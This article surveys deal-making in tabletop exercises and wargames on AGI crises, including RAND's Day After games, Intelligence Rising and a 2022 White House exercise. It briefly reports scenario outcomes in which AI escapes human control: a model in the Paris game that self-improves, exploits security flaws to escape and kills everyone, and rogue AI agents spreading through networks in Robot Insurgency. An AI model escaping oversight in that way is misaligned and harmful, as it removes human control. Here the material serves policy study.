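# Deal-making in tabletop exercises on AGI crises

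## What these exercises are and what counts as a deal in them

A tabletop exercise is a facilitated discussion in which participants take roles and decide how to respond to a fictional crisis. Since 2018, think tanks, researchers and governments have used these exercises to rehearse crises caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can. Many of the scenarios involve a rival state, usually China, so the players must decide whether to race it, threaten it or reach an agreement with it. Their choices interest people outside the exercises because governments have little real experience of bargaining over AI.

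Researchers disagree about the definition of AGI, with some requiring only that a machine match humans at every intellectual task and others that it be able to move quickly beyond human level. How much time players think they have depends on which definition they hold, as Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential*, an account of a scenario about a race with China.

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) describes two kinds of tabletop in its *Exercise Descriptions*. In a basic tabletop, the scenario stays fixed while the group works through a list of problems. In a more advanced one, the facilitator changes the situation during play by introducing scripted messages, such as a written note or a simulated telephone call. Neither kind deploys equipment or people. AGI exercises mostly follow the advanced pattern. However, FEMA's *Types of Training and Exercises*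 describes a tabletop as a stress-free discussion without time pressure, while an AGI group may have two hours to settle a global emergency.

The first reason to study AGI crises through exercises is that there has been no real one to study. In another *Infinite Potential* report, on a scenario called Robot Insurgency, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) argue that the effects of AGI could be very large and that nobody can say what form they will take. They therefore expect that US government policy will probably take shape through crises more than in advance. An exercise is a way to find out beforehand what officials would ask in such a crisis and what they would wish they had built.

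Researchers at RAND, the American nonprofit research organisation behind both reports, considered alternatives to exercises three decades ago for a study of nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, rejected a literature review because only a small part of the policy community publishes, interviews because they would take too long, and a questionnaire partly because percentages would suggest more precision than the sample could support. Those objections apply fairly well to AGI. An exercise instead provides a range of views and a list of open questions. Girven, describing RAND's AGI programme, says its goal is preparedness, not prediction.

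Different organizations sponsor these exercises. The US Air Force paid for the nuclear exercises. RAND started its AGI exercises on its own initiative and pays for them from operating income and gifts. Smith and colleagues list Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among the donors and state that donors have no influence on findings. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted the full-day exercise behind *AI National Security Scenarios*, by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. Tabletops are also useful outside government. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) drew on five RAND tabletops to study what business and civil society could do about AI risks.

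### RAND's Day After format

RAND's format takes its name from the nuclear exercises. Teams of six to 12 people acted as advisers to the US president. They began on "the Day Of" a critical change in some country's nuclear status and moved on to "the Day After", when somebody had used a nuclear weapon. They finished on "the Day Before", months or years before the crisis, and considered which policies might prevent or soften it. Each step ended in a decision memo to the president. In all, 239 people took part in at least one of the four scenarios.

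For AGI, RAND has shortened this to two hours with no preparation, so that the team can repeat a scenario with many different groups. A run (one playing of a scenario with one group) needs 10 to 16 people, whom the organisers choose for their careers and experience. In the Robot Insurgency runs, participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level body that advises the president on security, and the facilitator played the National Security Advisor who had called the meeting. The role play is light, so the person in the Treasury's seat speaks for the Treasury's interests without imitating any real Treasury Secretary. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and anything it doesn't change, including national politics, stays as it is today.

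In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on intelligence reports and public information about an unfolding crisis and takes questions. The facilitator then leads a discussion of objectives, options and likely consequences, and the group recommends a course of action for the president. The second turn opens with new information, usually bad. The group repeats the briefing and discussion, and at the end the facilitator has it reconsider its first recommendation. Some groups also "backcast", working backwards from the crisis to what somebody should have done before it.

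Notetakers record the discussion, and RAND analysts who watched it then compare the notes from several runs. They look for key issues, which are the judgements the group's advice depended on; capabilities that participants wished the government already had; and playbooks, which are plans that somebody should write in advance. The organiser publishes the results in an after-action report, which summarises what participants discussed and recommended.

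Such a summary involves a lot of interpretation. Notetakers record capabilities that a discussion only implied as well as those that participants asked for, and the Robot Insurgency team made small changes to the scenario between runs. Of the 50 people in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere, but the mix varied by group. One group had 11 officials and no analysts, and another had one official and 11 analysts. When a report in this series attributes a wish to "participants", it may be combining the views of groups as different as these.

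By October 2025 RAND had completed 52 runs over nine scenarios. Girven puts the total at more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run. By the summer of 2026 the count on RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games* had risen to "hundreds", run for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. The findings on any one scenario rest on far fewer runs: four for Robot Insurgency, six for the race with China, and ten, with 119 participants, for the AI-made virus that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe in their *Infinite Potential* report.

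### One government or several

The *Infinite Potential* exercises are single-government exercises. Every participant advises the US government, so no one can accept or refuse an offer on behalf of a foreign state. In a multi-party game, players act for rival states or companies and can bargain with each other. FEMA uses the word "game" for a simulation that often sets two or more teams in competition under fixed rules. Military usage also stresses the opponent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) treats a wargame as a process of adversarial challenge, usually with an umpire, in which the players' decisions drive events and those events shape their next decisions.

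Suppose a group advising the president decides to offer China a six-month halt in training new AI models. In a single-government exercise, this is a deal recommended, meaning the group has said what it would seek. The group has not learned whether China would hold out for 12 months, want chips in return, or agree and keep training in secret. The organisers can write a Chinese reply into the second turn, but then the scenario's writer has chosen the answer, quite possibly before the group thought of the offer. In a multi-party game, someone playing China hears the proposal and responds. If players for both sides accept the same terms, they have made a deal struck in play, and an observer can see what each side gave up, how long the talks took and whether the players kept to the terms.

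Some well-informed participants in RAND's exercises have recommended deals with China, but nobody was there to refuse on China's behalf. In the race scenario, the participants who worried most about safety favoured steps towards an "entente" with China. All four Robot Insurgency groups wanted a back channel to Beijing, a discreet line of contact set up before it is needed.

Millot and colleagues at RAND considered two-sided play, with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power, but decided against it. Separate games might go so differently that the researchers could not compare strategies across them, and running them would distract the staff from watching the players. This reasoning is sound if the aim is to survey opinion in Washington. For studying bargaining, however, leaving out the second team is a serious drawback, because much of the variation the designers wanted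 to avoid comes from the other side making its own decisions.

### From a telephone line to a treaty

Players who want a deal with a rival can seek anything from a telephone line to a treaty with inspectors. More ambitious deals require each side to give up more and check more, but this is only a rough ordering, since a licence for a small batch of chips requires less of either side than a long halt in development.

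Governments give up least when they agree to emergency contact. Each loses some secrecy, since it has to tell a rival that something has gone wrong, possibly before its own public knows. The United States and China promised each other an emergency channel in September 2026. The White House text, reproduced by ChinaTechNews.com in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provides for a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Whoever receives a message must be able to check that it is genuine and that the sender knows the facts. Getting the facts may be harder than proving that a message is genuine. An article in the Slovene newspaper Delo, *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, points out that a government can pass on only what it has learned from its own companies, and no US federal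 law obliges AI developers to report safety incidents. In China, several agencies share the supervision, and many of the best-qualified experts work at institutes that cannot demand a company's internal logs.

In a joint response to an incident, both governments act together against a shared danger, for instance by closing off networks so that a rogue AI agent cannot spread. Each has to reveal which of its own systems the agent has reached, and give up the chance to profit from the other's trouble. Before that, each has to establish who or what caused the attack, which is called attribution. Smith and colleagues' players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China around Taiwan while also asking China for deep cooperation against a rogue AI, so a wrong attribution would lead them to choose the wrong response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber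 misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that international negotiations proved too slow during the crisis, which is a reason to agree on the procedure before an incident occurs.

A mutual pause is an agreement by two or more parties to stop or slow specified AI development at the same time. Each gives up its chance at a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power for whoever reaches AGI first. Researchers at RAND have modelled the race as a choice whether to accelerate, in which a state weighs that advantage against dangers such as an uncontrolled AGI, new weapons of mass destruction in the hands of non-experts, or a war between great powers. A state that stops alone gives up the advantage but still faces much of the danger. The researchers grant that their model leaves out much of the real competition, but it suggests that the incentives will favour acceleration until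 the parties can coordinate on the basis of common knowledge of the risks. This means that each side sees the danger, knows that the other sees it, and knows that the other knows this.

A pause also needs a way to catch cheating. A data centre that trains a forbidden model may look much the same from outside as one that serves ordinary customers, so each party would probably want access to the other's machines or records. Each would also have to judge what the other's models can already do. Predd and colleagues' participants found that they needed help with such judgements even when a claim about a model's abilities came from an American company.

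In a chip deal, one side gets access to advanced AI chips in exchange for restraint, inspections or another concession. If the United States supplied chips to China, it would give up part of its lead in computing power, and China would still have the chips if its promises lapsed. China would give up some freedom to develop what it likes and would come to depend on a supplier that can stop deliveries, so it would need some assurance that the supply will last. The United States would need to be able to check who uses the chips and for what. Knowing where the chips are is not enough, because a company can rent computing power from machines in another country. US lawmakers want to extend export controls to such remote access, according to Outlook India's *A New AI Dialogue, An Old Chip War*.

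Chips work as a bargaining asset because American companies, above all Nvidia, design processors that Chinese AI developers want, and the US government decides which of them China may buy. The best chips stay off limits, while officials license others, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. By May 2026 they had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, as Myre (2026) reports in *Business opportunity or security threat?*, and the buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as linked to China's military. Officials can also tighten the rules at short notice, as they did in the week of a visit by Trump to China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). China has leverage of its own in minerals. It held back retaliation and extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium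 and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), but it can end that pause. Americans disagree about how best to use chips as leverage. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that sales would make China dependent on American chips and slow its own chipmakers, which implies that withholding chips would help China do without them sooner. Dmitri Alperovitch, the founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Myre that the sales were like selling rockets to the Soviet Union to win the moon race. If he is right, the US loses leverage whenever it allows a sale without getting a concession in return.

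A treaty with inspection requires the most from its parties. The nuclear exercises produced a fairly full sketch of one, called "virtual abolition". The major powers would give up nearly all their nuclear weapons, keeping a small number to deter attacks on their own territory and the capacity to build more if someone cheated. Inspectors would make highly intrusive visits on demand, giving enough warning for escalating economic and political sanctions and, if necessary, conventional military action. An AI version would presumably mean letting foreign inspectors into data centres and laboratories that hold military secrets and some of the most valuable commercial property in the world.

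Millot and colleagues also saw a danger in successful disarmament. Once the large arsenals are gone, a state that builds weapons in secret needs far fewer of them to overturn the existing order. An AI treaty would have a similar weakness, since the lower the level of AI capability at which honest signatories stop, the less a cheat has to achieve to overtake them.

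## The first AI race games: Intelligence Rising and a White House exercise, 2018–2025

The earliest exercises about a race to AGI were multi-party games, so players could make and break deals with their rivals. In July 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried out a role-play on AI strategy with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, 2025). Avin then developed it with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. From 2018 it grew into Intelligence Rising, which the three have since run for students, think tanks, AI companies and insurers.

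### Free role-play

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) covers more than 30 events, each with between 3 and 70 participants. The game had hardly any rules for the first two years. Players could be a president, a defence ministry, a technology company, a campaign group or the EU, and could attempt anything they thought of. A game ran for four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In every turn, the players negotiated and then took some actions in public and others in private. The facilitator decided the outcomes, sometimes with a random number generator, and described the new state of the world. The designers wanted play to be realistic without being too cautious, so they suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely.

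One game had three players, who played the presidents of the United States, China and the EU. It ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, a universal basic income that kept most people content, and press reports that somebody had developed AGI. The sources for those reports were anywhere from 25% to 75% confident that it was safe.

International agreements on AI, industry-wide agreements and joint safety work between companies each came up in at least one of the free games. Avin and colleagues don't say how often, and they admit that the games varied so much that patterns are hard to find. Their remarks on when agreement came easily are based on a small number of later, more structured games with eight fixed roles: the Chinese president and defence minister, the US president and secretary of defense, and the chief executive and head of AI research at both Alphabet and the Chinese company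 Tencent.

In these games, cooperation on safety and some limits on destabilising uses of AI helped everyone and were often necessary for a good outcome for all. Players agreed more easily if they were already inclined to cooperate, or if they started early and kept building on what they had agreed. It also helped if they recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology close to completion or a major accident. They sometimes then forgave earlier spying, sabotage and poaching of researchers. Some alliances between governments were stable.

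How cooperative a player feels is weak evidence of how a real government would act. The other two conditions, recognising the threat and starting early, are more useful but hard to meet together, because a threat is easiest to recognise when it is close, and by then it is too late to start early. In almost all of these games, players put everything they could spare into more advanced AI, even after earlier advances had done damage and when they could not say what the next one would be good for.

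### How Intelligence Rising works

The designers built the first fully structured version at a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 and moved the game online in 2020 because of the pandemic. The game usually has four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the US and Chinese governments, and the other two play an American company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu.

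Each turn represents two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team gets two policy actions, which can be anything from offering visas to AI researchers to blockading Taiwan, so a government that uses one on a treaty has only one left. Each team also divides its AI research capacity among projects. It can keep actions and research secret, in which case the facilitator tells only that team the result. The facilitator decides what succeeds using judgement, dice and the teams' scores for budget, soft power (influence without force), hard power (mainly military) and cyber power. Some actions face extra hurdles. A US team that tries to nationalise a company, for instance, may have to overcome opposition in Congress or a court challenge.

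Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which others. The tree has two lanes of four levels each. One lane covers AI that handles language and models the world. The other covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in increasingly complex environments. The fourth level leads to what the designers call radically transformative AI (RTAI), which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team can build RTAI either as AGI, which in the game means an agent that pursues goals, or as "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of more specialised systems.

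New AI products have harmful side effects, called "concerns", which lower a global stability score unless someone deals with them. The score starts at 7 out of 10 and can fall to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The designers also made AI advance faster in the game than they expected in reality, partly to keep the politics familiar throughout. This leaves negotiators less time. The designers later found, though, that real progress had been surprisingly close to the game's technology tree.

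Safety is a separate line of research that competes with everything else for the same capacity. When a team deploys RTAI, the facilitator rolls dice to determine whether the system is safe. If several teams deploy, each rolls separately, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending for everybody. If each system had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), two systems would both be safe only 64% of the time, and three would all be safe about half the time. An agreement that reduced the number of competing projects would therefore help even if it made no single project safer.

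Security depends on cyber power. A team with a lot of it can steal or sabotage a rival's research. Companies and governments can pool their defences, but the attacker may still win the dice roll. A team leading in research can therefore lose its lead in a single turn, along with any bargaining power that came with it.

Most games end when someone deploys RTAI, a roll determines whether it is safe, and the facilitator describes what follows. A few end earlier because one side gains a decisive advantage in cyber power. Each team has its own conditions for winning, and under some conditions everyone loses. A government can win by building up soft, hard or cyber power, so it has reason to distrust a deal that would reduce any of them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum.

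### What became of agreements in 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher facilitated 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours of play. A typical game had 8 to 12 participants, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. To collect what the facilitators had learned, Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, gave them notes on their respective sessions. Each facilitator then listed his observations separately, and the three sorted the lists together.

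Facilitators filled in a form for 17 of the games, which included a question about how large a part agreements between states or companies had played. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't publish the answers, and they give almost no counts of events in the games. An earlier version of the study, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), adds a discussion of what made games go well but doesn't count deals either. The table gives Gruetzemacher and colleagues' wording for the events that matter most to deal-making.

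| Event | How often, in the authors' words |
|---|---|
| An agreement to slow RTAI or develop it jointly | "the few games" |
| At least one party cheats on such an agreement | "usually" |
| A race leads to talks near the end | "often" |
| Those talks find terms that suit both states | they "usually fail" to |
| Players pause before AGI | no frequency given |
| A team delays deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | "no team" |
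| At least one team argues for AI safety | "almost every game" |
| Teams deceive each other | "most games" |
| More than one team reaches RTAI on the last turn | "often" |
| The side that is behind attacks the leader | "quite a few games" |
| Somebody uses nuclear weapons | "a few games" |
| China invades Taiwan mainly over chips | "around a third of the most recent games" |

Agreements to slow down were rare, and most of them did not hold. The United States and China typically led them, with support from the companies. The facilitator could then run what the designers call a defection check, asking each party in secret whether it would comply or try to cheat. The more work the players had put into verification, the harder the facilitator made it to cheat. At least one team with a lot of research capacity usually tried anyway. In one example, the Microsoft team signs a treaty not to push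 the frontier of AI until all the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret.

The defection check may have produced some of this cheating, because a player who is privately asked about breaking a treaty just after signing it may treat cheating as an expected move. A game can't test whether treaties hold unless players can cheat, and real governments can think of cheating without being prompted. But the share of broken agreements depends on how easy the facilitator made it to break them, so even an exact count would be a poor guide to real treaties.

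Timing had a clearer effect. Races often led to talks in the last turns, especially when players portrayed American or Chinese leaders realistically. With little time left, the two governments usually failed to find terms that suited both. When they did rush out an agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game ended in cyberattacks or fighting within minutes. This fits the designers' observation in 2019 that starting early helped. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good ending came when players recognised the size of the problem early, built trust over years of game time and then signed treaties with strict verification. Yet players seldom prioritised auditing the companies, which could have exposed secret research.

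The facilitators also found that players often did better when they paused AI development before reaching AGI or its equivalent, because a pause left time to check that the systems were safe. They concede that such caution may be unrealistic, and they don't say how many games included a pause or whether both sides had agreed to it. Whether both sides agreed matters because we would learn different things about bargaining from a mutual pause than from one leading team's decision to stop.

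Despite these pauses, no team in the 43 games chose to delay deployment on safety grounds once it had RTAI, although the facilitator explicitly offered that option in almost all of them. Many of the players knew about AI risk and had argued for safety earlier in the game. The two findings are compatible if the players who paused did so while RTAI was still some way off. For a negotiator, this would mean that a deal has to take effect before anyone has a finished system, since no team was willing to hold back at the last moment.

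### Companies, elections and the fear of losing

Companies cooperated mostly inside their own national blocs. Players for China and its technology company tended to sit at the same table and plan their moves together without being told to. The American government often had to offer its companies something for their cooperation, such as lighter regulation, and they still went behind its back much more often than the Chinese companies did. By the middle of the game, American companies had often set up a joint safety body or a partnership with the government. Companies usually cooperated only when a government made them, through nationalisation in China or a public-private partnership in the United States. Even in a partnership, the American company often kept the final say over whether to deploy RTAI. An American president who signed a treaty in the game was therefore promising restraint on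 behalf of companies the government did not fully control.

American elections were another weak point. The facilitator held one every two turns, with a dice roll that took the economy and public unrest into account. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust and existing agreements, because the new president's players dropped the old strategy. This may reflect the players more than the party, since many of them came from circles already worried about AI risk, and the facilitators noticed that even Americans were not good at switching between presidents of different parties. In reality, a Republican president promised China an emergency channel in September 2026. Whichever party wins, though, an agreement may not outlast the government that signed it.

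Theft did more damage than either. Teams in all kinds of games stole AI models or the secrets behind them, often without the victim noticing until the last turns. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in research while the other led in cyber power, so the research leader had the most to lose and was the easier target. A successful theft late in the game put the two sides level again, which sometimes led them to negotiate and sometimes set off more attacks.

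Running the games convinced the facilitators that a pause or a joint safety programme is not enough. They often saw careful safety work wasted because the state that was behind started a conflict. That state's players feared that the winner's values and power would become permanent, so a safe Chinese or American AGI could seem as threatening to them as an unsafe one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore favour an agreement that whoever reaches RTAI first will let other countries keep their independence and form of government. They say they have become more accepting of a Chinese victory over the years, provided that such an agreement protects the West.

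Unlike the arrangements that governments usually discuss, such a guarantee covers what happens after the race rather than its speed. It is also very hard to enforce, because once a state has RTAI, perhaps nobody will be strong enough to hold it to its word. The facilitators suggest building the commitment into the AI systems themselves and letting the other side verify it, but they recognise that this would give a rival unprecedented access to a country's most secret technology. The parties would also have to agree on what independence means. If China promised to let Western countries build their own RTAI, it might later find the promise too burdensome, and Western countries would then depend on Chinese systems that follow Chinese censorship rules. A promise to respect states' independence would also immediately raise the question of Taiwan.

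The study does not list emergency channels or chip deals among the games' recurring features, though some teams may have arranged them, since it describes broad patterns rather than individual games. Chips were a source of conflict in most games. Teams competed for them, and blockades of Taiwan increased mistrust and slowed AI development without stopping it.

### How the races ended

Without an agreement, the side that was behind often had to choose between accepting defeat and attacking. In quite a few games it attacked, usually with a government and its company acting together. In a typical case, China and Tencent discover that Alphabet is close to RTAI and launch a cyber operation to stop the project or steal it. Late in the game, players used military force for the same purpose. The facilitators never saw fighting improve an ending. It destroyed data centres, led to the loss of researchers'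 lives or work, interrupted safety research and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy quickly.

When both governments mostly left AI to the companies, American firms tended to get ahead and neglect safety, and China sometimes responded with violence. In other games no one attacked in time, and often several teams reached RTAI on the final turn. Each then rolled for safety, with the poor joint odds described above. Companies that had neglected safety research tried to catch up on it at the end or asked governments to fund it.

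Games that China won often had good safety outcomes because its players tended to prioritize safe AI and behave more predictably than the American team. This is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act, since most participants were American or European and many felt less comfortable playing China than a Western government. They may have portrayed a China that suited the argument for cooperation, and their own politics may similarly have influenced how they portrayed Republican presidents.

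Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many games ended in catastrophe, with or without an agreement, so their study can't be used to calculate how much a deal improved the odds. They do report that even when the parties had agreed to slow down until RTAI was demonstrably safe, and nobody had managed to cheat, the facilitator typically still rolled dice to decide the ending. The designers chose this rule to reflect how hard the technical problem may be. Players deciding whether to keep an agreement would have known that they could keep it and still lose everything.

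### The Paris game

The journalist Billy Perrigo followed a game of Intelligence Rising in Paris for *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* (TIME, August 2025). The 12 players were former government officials, academics and AI researchers, and Gruetzemacher moderated. An hour in, when the game had reached 2026, the US team blocked all chip exports to China. Gruetzemacher told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, home to the world's most advanced chip factories.

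The reasoning is plausible. As long as China can buy chips, a war that might wreck the factories would threaten part of its own supply. A complete ban removes much of that deterrent and gives China more reason to want the factories for itself. Gruetzemacher and his colleagues had also seen players for China invade for this reason in a good number of earlier games. In Paris, however, the moderator raised the odds, not the Chinese team, and TIME doesn't report that an invasion followed. The episode is better evidence of what the game's designers expect from a chip ban than of how players for China, let alone Chinese officials, would respond to one.

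The ban could have led to a chip deal, but TIME describes no offer by the US team to resume sales and no counter-offer from the Chinese team. Perrigo covers a game lasting hours in only part of an article and may have left out failed talks, but he mentions no agreement at any stage.

Later in the game, breakthroughs brought human-level AI within reach by 2027. None of the teams had put any resources into safety research that turn. Gruetzemacher warned them that even if they avoided a war, an AI catastrophe was now a matter of time, but that the world might stand a chance if they found a way to work together. The teams distrusted each other and kept racing. In 2027 one team deployed a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, found security flaws that let it escape human control, and eventually killed everyone with new nanotechnology.

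Even an open hint from the moderator didn't produce a deal. The deploying team went ahead despite its doubts, as every deploying team did in the 43-game study. But Gruetzemacher, the moderator, had a message to convey, telling TIME he hoped players would leave with a more visceral sense of how fast things can go wrong. The rules also assume that powerful AI will arrive soon and is likely to be dangerous.

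TIME doesn't say when the Paris game took place. The appendix to Gruetzemacher and colleagues lists only one game for a French client, an insurance company in December 2020, and Avin ran that one alone. The Paris game therefore doesn't seem to be one of the 43. It most likely took place between the end of the study in July 2024 and the article's publication in August 2025. It could be slightly older if it used a newer version of the rules, introduced in 2023, because the study excluded games with those rules.

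### The White House exercise of 2022

The US government has played out the race too. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he started a planning process to prepare for the possible arrival of AGI. Officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence met in the White House Situation Room. They tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, which included, in Sullivan's words, "playing them against each other" under different circumstances.

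That sounds like a multi-party game, but Sullivan may equally have meant that a single group worked through moves and countermoves on paper, as in a single-government exercise. The details remain classified. TIME doesn't give the number of meetings or participants or describe the scenarios.

Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended, and TIME reports no result on deals. His account leaves unclear whether the officials considered an emergency channel, a pause or a trade in chips, or whether anyone playing China would have accepted one. Those details would be especially useful because the participants came from the departments that would have to negotiate and carry out a real agreement, whereas most Intelligence Rising players were students, researchers or company staff.

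His later remarks only hint at what he took from the process. He told TIME that he had grown more worried in office that AI could go catastrophically wrong, and that governments should take extremely seriously the possibility of dramatically misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. In February 2025 he said he saw no contradiction between AI safety and a vigorous effort to win the race, since there was little point in beating China to a technology that then worked against the United States. An American government could act on that view by itself, by making its own companies more careful, so his remarks don't show whether his officials found any terms that China might accept.

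## RAND's exercises of 2025: a race with China and a rogue AI

RAND has published far more about its exercises than the White House has about Sullivan's. In October 2025, it released after-action reports on two scenarios, Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, both played in the two-turn Day After format. In Two Moonshots, China is racing to build AGI, and participants disagreed over whether to outdo it or negotiate with it. In Robot Insurgency, uncontrolled AI agents spread through the world's networks, and all four groups called cooperation with China vital.

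No Chinese team took part in any of these ten runs, so everything the participants wanted from Beijing was a deal recommended.

### Two Moonshots

The scenario opens with reports from US intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Much of the discussion was about American industry. Predd and colleagues report that participants debated what was holding AI companies back and often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Participants also saw opportunities to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified data. A president could do all of this without consulting China, though Beijing would probably notice and have another reason to move faster.

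In Girven's description of the scenario, China announces the programme publicly. Predd and colleagues wrote the after-action report, so their version is probably accurate. The difference matters for diplomacy because a president can answer a public announcement with a public offer. If he knows about the programme only from spies, raising the subject reveals what they have found out, and China can deny that there is anything to discuss.

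Participants also had to decide whether the plan to reach AGI in 12 months was credible, which depended on how close Chinese developers already were. If the group overestimated their progress, it might push the United States into a race against a programme that was not going to succeed, but if it underestimated their progress, it would lose most of the time available to respond or negotiate.

In the second turn, a leading American AI company tells the government that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct support. The claim is explicit, but the company has an obvious interest in being believed, and participants again wanted a way to check it. They also wanted the government to set up a framework for working with such companies as AI becomes more powerful. The recurring themes that Girven lists from the six runs include credible technical verification,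 faster analysis of AI threats, and the ability to act at short notice.

The company's claim also changes the bargaining position. In the first turn the United States faces a rival that might overtake it, whereas in the second it may already have won. Any offer of restraint would now come from the apparent leader, and the government would have to stop an American company from using or extending what it had just built. No team in the 43 games of Intelligence Rising held back a finished system on safety grounds. But the leader has the most to offer, and a rival that thinks it has lost might be more willing to listen, though it might also be more willing to attack.

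### What divided the participants

Participants disagreed about how much it would hurt the United States if China reached AGI before an American company did. The harm depended largely on whether being first brings a lasting advantage. A latecomer may never catch up if AGI lets the leading country improve its AI, weapons and economy faster than others can, but being first is worth much less if rivals can copy or steal the system within months. Participants wanted the government to be able to find out quickly which of these was true.

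Some of the options might have helped American AI development but made the security relationship with China less stable, especially in a crisis. How seriously participants considered these options depended on what they thought a first-mover advantage would consist of and lead to. Risking a confrontation can make sense if the alternative is permanent inferiority. But participants couldn't test whether that was the alternative in a two-hour exercise, and a real government might not be able to test it in the 12 months that the scenario allowed.

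The expectation of an overwhelming and enduring advantage may be dangerous even if it is wrong. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that an all-out race driven by this expectation poses serious security risks for the United States. Frelinger adds, in the podcast RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), that countries acting on expectations about the future will behave rather unpredictably and have many chances to misunderstand each other. He and Mueller want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against AI-enabled military forces. Their strategy is meant neither to win the race nor to slow it. A participant in Two Moonshots who distrusted both a crash programme and a deal could have recommended something similar, since this approach doesn't need China's consent.

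The groups also disagreed about safety. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity recommended countering Chinese progress or accelerating American progress. Those who stressed safety were prepared to give up some of the advantage over China to reach an "entente", a friendly understanding that falls short of an alliance. In their summary, Predd and colleagues don't specify the terms of the entente or how many participants favoured it. The word could cover anything from regular talks to a mutual pause, though a telephone line alone wouldn't really require giving up an advantage.

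In RAND's interview *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, who directs the division that runs the exercises, described the dilemma underlying them. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project makes sense for a country that wants to lead, but it might spur China to race. A moratorium until developers are certain they can control the technology would address the danger of a rogue AI, but China or another country might use the time to get ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon.

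A moratorium that China joined would avoid that last problem for as long as China kept to it. So the case for an entente depends heavily on whether China would agree and comply. Two Moonshots is also a harder case than Mitre's, because China has already started its crash programme. The United States would have to persuade China to abandon a project to which it had committed $200 billion.

The participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

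This would probably make a deal harder to reach. The procedures are slow partly because they involve so many departments, including those that would have to negotiate an agreement and check compliance with it. An administration that leaves out these departments to save time may also leave out the officials best placed to notice that China is open to an offer.

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as how long a lead would last and how dangerous the systems would be, so better evidence could in principle narrow it. RAND's later exercises don't suggest that this will happen quickly. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games in which players faced a domestic version of the same choice and found no easy answer. Adopting AI fast enough to keep up with China could worsen unrest at home, but if the country slowed down, it could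 lose economic and geopolitical ground.

Three people who worked on the 2025 exercises have since tried to bring the two camps closer. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity needs both a way of living with AI that leaves people with meaningful agency and enough stability between rival powers for anyone to build it. They consider the two goals interdependent. If they are right, participants who wanted to protect America's position and participants who wanted an entente each wanted something that the other side's plan required. But a president would still have to decide how much of a lead to give up and what to ask for in return.

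### The four Robot Insurgency groups

RAND ran Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues give the make-up of each group.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
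| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

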